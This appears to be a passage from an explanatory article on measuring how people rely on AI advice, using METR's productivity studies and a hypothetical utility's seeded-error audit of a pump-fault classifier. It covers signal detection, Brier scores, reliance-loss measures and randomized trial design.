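The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, though both confidence intervals include no change. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these figures as unreliable and probably an underestimate of the time saved. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to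 $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Self-reported gains have become very large. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

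Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about their trust and their intention to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the answers predicted behaviour perfectly, a manager couldn't tell from them whether the advice people followed was right.

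### An audit with 20 known errors

A seeded-error audit measures behaviour directly. Suppose the utility's engineers review 100 of the classifier's labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, without knowing which. Two rates describe their mistakes:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose the utility is choosing between course A, a course of stories about AI failures, and course B, a course of practice with vibration traces. The figures below are invented.

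| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 | 75 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.08 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 80 | 89 |
| Cost of mistakes | 144 | 92 | 65 |

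Both courses look successful on the overreliance rate alone, but after course A the engineers also rejected three times as many correct outputs as before. Neither rate by itself can distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. For example, someone who rejects every output has an overreliance rate of zero.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate sensitivity from response bias. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how sound each output is and accepts every output above some cut-off. Right outputs seem sounder than wrong ones on average, but the impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

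d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Before training, the engineers accepted 95% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, so d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. d′ is zero for a reviewer who accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. c is negative when a reviewer tends to accept outputs and positive when they tend to reject them.

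Course A moved the cut-off a long way but hardly improved sensitivity. If the engineers had learned nothing and simply become suspicious enough to accept only 40% of wrong outputs, they would still have accepted about 65 of the 80 right ones, close to the 68 they did accept. After course B, they rejected more than twice as many wrong outputs as before, but only one more right output.

The formula doesn't work if someone accepts all or none of either group, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count. The formula also assumes that impressions of right outputs vary as much as impressions of wrong ones. Because d′ depends on how obvious the planted errors are, the utility can compare two courses only on errors of similar difficulty.

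### What the mistakes cost

Sensitivity doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. In the simplest case, the output is a yes-or-no label, and the crew acts on the opposite label when the engineers reject it. The engineers make 82 correct decisions before training (76 right outputs accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected), 80 after course A and 89 after course B, so by this measure course A was slightly harmful.

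But accepting a wrong label may cost much more than rejecting a right one. If it costs ten times as much, the total cost before training is 14 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 144. Course A reduces this to 92 and course B to 65. Course A mostly made the engineers more suspicious, but the utility still benefits because they had been far too willing to accept labels. Course A saves money whenever accepting a wrong label costs more than about 1.3 times as much as rejecting a right one.

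The audit's costs don't carry over directly to normal work, because 20% of the audit's labels are wrong, compared with about 5% of the classifier's usual labels. If the engineers kept the same acceptance rates at work, their mistakes would cost about 398 per 1,000 labels before training, 343 after course A and 209 after course B. If the supplier then improved the classifier until only 1% of labels were wrong, the costs would be about 120, 189 and 92. Course A would do more harm than good once fewer than about 3% of labels were wrong. Acceptance rates would probably change too, because people check less when errors become rarer.

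The audit also has too few wrong outputs to give precise answers. The margin of error (95%) for a fall in overreliance from 70% to 40% is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.29

or 29 percentage points. The true fall could be anywhere from about 1 point to 59. The same problem affects course B's apparently impressive gain in sensitivity. The increase of 0.94 has a margin of about 1.03, so this audit couldn't rule out that the course had no effect on sensitivity at all. With 200 wrong outputs and 800 right ones, the margins would shrink to about 9 points and 0.33.

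### Recording a first answer

An engineer who accepts a right label may have followed the classifier or may have reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if the two agreed from the start. This leaves two measures:

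relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite the AI's wrong answer / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

The planner in the earlier example judges 200 pumps alone and disagrees with the classifier about 28 of them. The classifier is right in 19 of these cases and the planner in nine. After seeing the classifier's labels, the planner switches to its answer in 15 of the 19 and keeps the right answer in three of the nine. Relative AI reliance is therefore 15/19, or 79%, and relative self-reliance is 3/9, or 33%.

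Many studies report a simpler measure, the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The planner's switch fraction is 75% (21 of 28), but a planner who picked at random which 21 answers to switch would have the same score.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI system classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers selected 16 on which it was right half the time. All participants saw the system's answer, and some also saw which words had influenced it.

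| | Answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words made people more willing to take right advice, a change that a trust questionnaire would have missed. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% rate of rejecting wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. This is doubtful, because people who saw only the answer switched to right advice in about 30% of cases and to wrong advice in about 28%. They seem to have kept their own answers most of the time, whatever the quality of the advice. The two measures are useful only as a pair, because a high score on one may simply reflect stubbornness or deference.

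Combining how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice into one score hides this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The score rose because people followed more of the right advice, and the experiment gives no evidence that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

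Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, such as a fault that neither the planner nor the classifier recognises. These may be the most dangerous errors. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour the utility wants to measure, because people who judge a pump before seeing its label defer to the label less. An audit could ask for a first answer on half the cases and show the label immediately on the other half, as the normal screen does.

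### Scoring engineers' forecasts

An accept-or-reject decision doesn't show how sure the engineer was. The audit can also ask for the probability that each label is right. This tests the engineer's confidence, which is separate from any confidence score the classifier gives. The Brier score is the average squared error of these forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. If 80 of 100 labels are right, three engineers might score as follows.

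| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every label | 0.1825 |
| 80% for every label | 0.16 |
| 95% for 75 labels (72 right) and 35% for 25 labels (8 right) | 0.0835 |

The first engineer overtrusts the classifier. The second knows exactly how accurate it is but can't tell which labels are wrong. The third knows where to look for errors and is also well calibrated, since 96% of the labels in the first group and 32% of those in the second were right.

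Statisticians can split the score to show these differences:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate variance

The base-rate variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three engineers. The first engineer's calibration error adds (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, and the second has no calibration error. The third has a calibration error of only 0.0003, and discrimination subtracts 0.0768. A lecture on the classifier's true accuracy could bring the first engineer's estimates in line with the second's, but only an ability to recognise doubtful labels could produce the third's. One overall estimate, like the ones Onagh and Nayebi's developers gave for their programs, would show only the improvement in calibration.

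The Brier score has weaknesses too. If 98% of labels were right, an engineer who couldn't spot any errors could forecast 98% every time and score 0.0196, far better than the third engineer. The utility should therefore compare scores only on the same cases, or on sets with the same share of wrong labels. The score also penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, and it doesn't measure what people do with their forecasts. An engineer could give a label a 35% chance of being right and still accept it because no crew is free to check.

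### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

Counting every accepted error as overreliance can lead to a contradiction. The planner who judged 200 pumps was right about 189 of them. Accepting every label would have given 190, so the planner appears to have relied on the classifier too little. But the planner made ten mistakes in cases where the two had disagreed, six by accepting a wrong label and four by rejecting a right one. By that count, the planner appears to have relied on the classifier too much.

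Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition causes this contradiction because it is based on how each decision turned out. A planner who cannot tell which disagreements the classifier would get wrong, and so sensibly defers to it in all of them, would get a relative self-reliance of zero.

They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and judge it by its effect on the expected payoff. They then compare a person's actual payoff, B, with three others:

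- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own answer.
- The benchmark, R, comes from an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information in each case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, comes from the same ideal decision-maker, who must now follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

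discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of what the person and the AI could gain by combining their knowledge.

A simplified version of the method works for the audit. It uses all 100 outputs, since the audit has no first answers, and compares the engineers with a reviewer who recognises every error. Before training, the engineers accepted 90 outputs, at a total cost of 144. A perfect reviewer who had to accept 90 would take the 80 right ones and ten wrong ones, at a cost of 100. The other 44 came from the engineers' choice of which 90 outputs to accept.

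| | Total cost | From accepting too many or too few | From accepting the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 144 | 100 | 44 |
| After course A | 92 | 4 | 88 |
| After course B | 65 | 10 | 55 |

Course A almost eliminated the first kind of loss, which accounts for all the savings. Although d′ rose slightly, the second kind doubled, because a perfect reviewer who accepts only 76 outputs can avoid every wrong one. Another course that made the engineers more suspicious would do little good.

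Comparing the engineers with a baseline rule that needs no judgement is just as informative. Rejecting all 100 outputs would cost 80, which is less than the engineers' mistakes cost even after course A. Only the engineers who took course B did better than this rule. At the classifier's normal error rate, the best simple rule is to accept everything, at a cost of 500 per 1,000 labels. All three groups would do better than that.

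Guo and colleagues used the full method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so changing how much they trusted the AI overall would hardly have helped.

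In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. In an audit with the same flaw, good judgement would barely improve the planners' results. The utility should therefore include enough cases where the trace or a meter reading gives planners a real chance of correcting the classifier.

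The main difficulty with this method is defining the ideal decision-maker. A perfect reviewer is too high a standard, because some errors leave no sign in the evidence. Guo and colleagues estimate a more realistic benchmark from the data, but they can only give upper and lower bounds for it when every case is different, as with written work orders.

### Agreement is not calibration

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers often measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance the same way, by counting how often people agree with the AI. Typically, researchers make the system more or less trustworthy and check whether agreement rises and falls with its trustworthiness.

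In the audit, engineers could seem perfectly calibrated by accepting 80% of the outputs, the same share the classifier gets right, and still have a higher overreliance rate than before training. If they picked 80 of the 100 outputs at random, they would accept about 64 right outputs and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis exclude agreement and switch fractions from their list of measures of appropriate reliance, although eight of the 22 studies in their review report agreement fraction and eight report switch fraction.

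Benk and Sokol's broader criticism also applies to the better measures, which all assume that someone knows the right answer, that it stays the same, and that everyone agrees on the question. Benk and Sokol accept these assumptions for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes in advance. They consider them a mistake in large-world problems, where the goals or possibilities are unclear. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI system for the shortest path and gets the correct answer, then slips on that path in a storm and is injured. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, but the better decision might have been to wait or turn back. They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which needs known payoffs and an ideal answer.

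This criticism matters little for the pump labels, because a bearing is either failing or not, and the crew can open the pump to check. It matters more if a manager asks the agent whether to rebuild an old station or keep repairing it. The right choice depends on future rainfall, budgets and how much flooding the town will tolerate, so no audit can mark the agent's answer right or wrong. The utility could still check whether the manager considered other options and recorded the reasons for the choice, though Benk and Sokol admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends badly.

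Many ordinary outputs fall between these extremes. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLM outputs can be partly correct, which makes a single accept-or-reject score too crude. A draft work order may name the right pump but the wrong part. The audit can score each item on the utility's checklist separately, so a planner gets credit for catching the wrong part even after missing a bad date.

### A trial of the course

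A before-and-after comparison can mislead the utility even with good measures. The second audit may be easier, people may have learned how audits work, or news of a burst main may have made everyone careful that month. If the utility trains only the people who scored worst, their scores would probably rise even without the training, because some of them were unlucky the first time. A trial that randomly assigns people to training avoids these problems, because they affect the trained and untrained groups equally.

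Published experiments can't replace a team's own measurements of reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and few followed how reliance develops over time.

The utility could run the trial in five steps:

1. Everyone completes a first audit. The utility then draws lots to decide who takes the course now and who takes it after the trial. If planners on the same shift discuss their work constantly, it should assign whole shifts instead of individuals.
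2. The waiting group spends the same day on ordinary technical training, so that a day away from work can't explain any difference.
3. A week later, both groups review a new set of outputs from pumps and failures that appeared in neither the first audit nor the course. The people who score the answers don't know who has taken the course.
4. Three months later, both groups review another new set, to show whether the effect lasts.
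5. Soon afterwards, both groups review outputs from a different version of the classifier, with the same notice of the change that they would get at work.

The last step tests whether people learned to check the evidence or just memorised a list of unreliable pumps that a new version can make out of date. The utility doesn't have to wait for the supplier's next update, because an older version with different errors would also work.

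Smaller effects take more people to detect. If each person reviews 20 wrong outputs, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, about six people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 70% to 40%. Detecting the difference between course A (40%) and course B (30%) with the same probability would take about 51 people per group. A single utility could test whether a course has a large effect, but would have to join with others to find out which of two good courses is better. Six people per group is a bare minimum, since one unusual planner could change the result.

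Missed faults will be harder to collect than false alarms, so the utility may have to borrow recordings from other utilities. It should still report the two kinds of error separately.

Before the trial starts, the managers should write down which measure will decide the result and how much worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a right one. Otherwise, once the results are in, a supporter of course A could judge it by the overreliance rate and a critic could judge it by the number of correct decisions. The utility should also analyze people in their original groups, even if they miss part of the course. If it excludes the busiest planners because they dropped out, the trained group will look better than it is.

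METR's second experiment shows how badly such losses can distort a trial. The utility has an advantage here because both groups keep using the classifier, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot with a similar design, in which everyone used AI on the same task but was randomly assigned one of two models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A fixed task also prevents people from holding back jobs they don't want to do without AI.

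People know that an audit is a test, so they may check more carefully than they do in normal work. After the trial, the utility could place one wrong work order a week among the real ones. It would tell the planners in advance that it does this, but not when. Software must withdraw the wrong order before it reaches a crew, even if a planner approves it. A year would give about 50 results. If planners caught 60% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the utility could tell if checking was much worse at work than in the audit.
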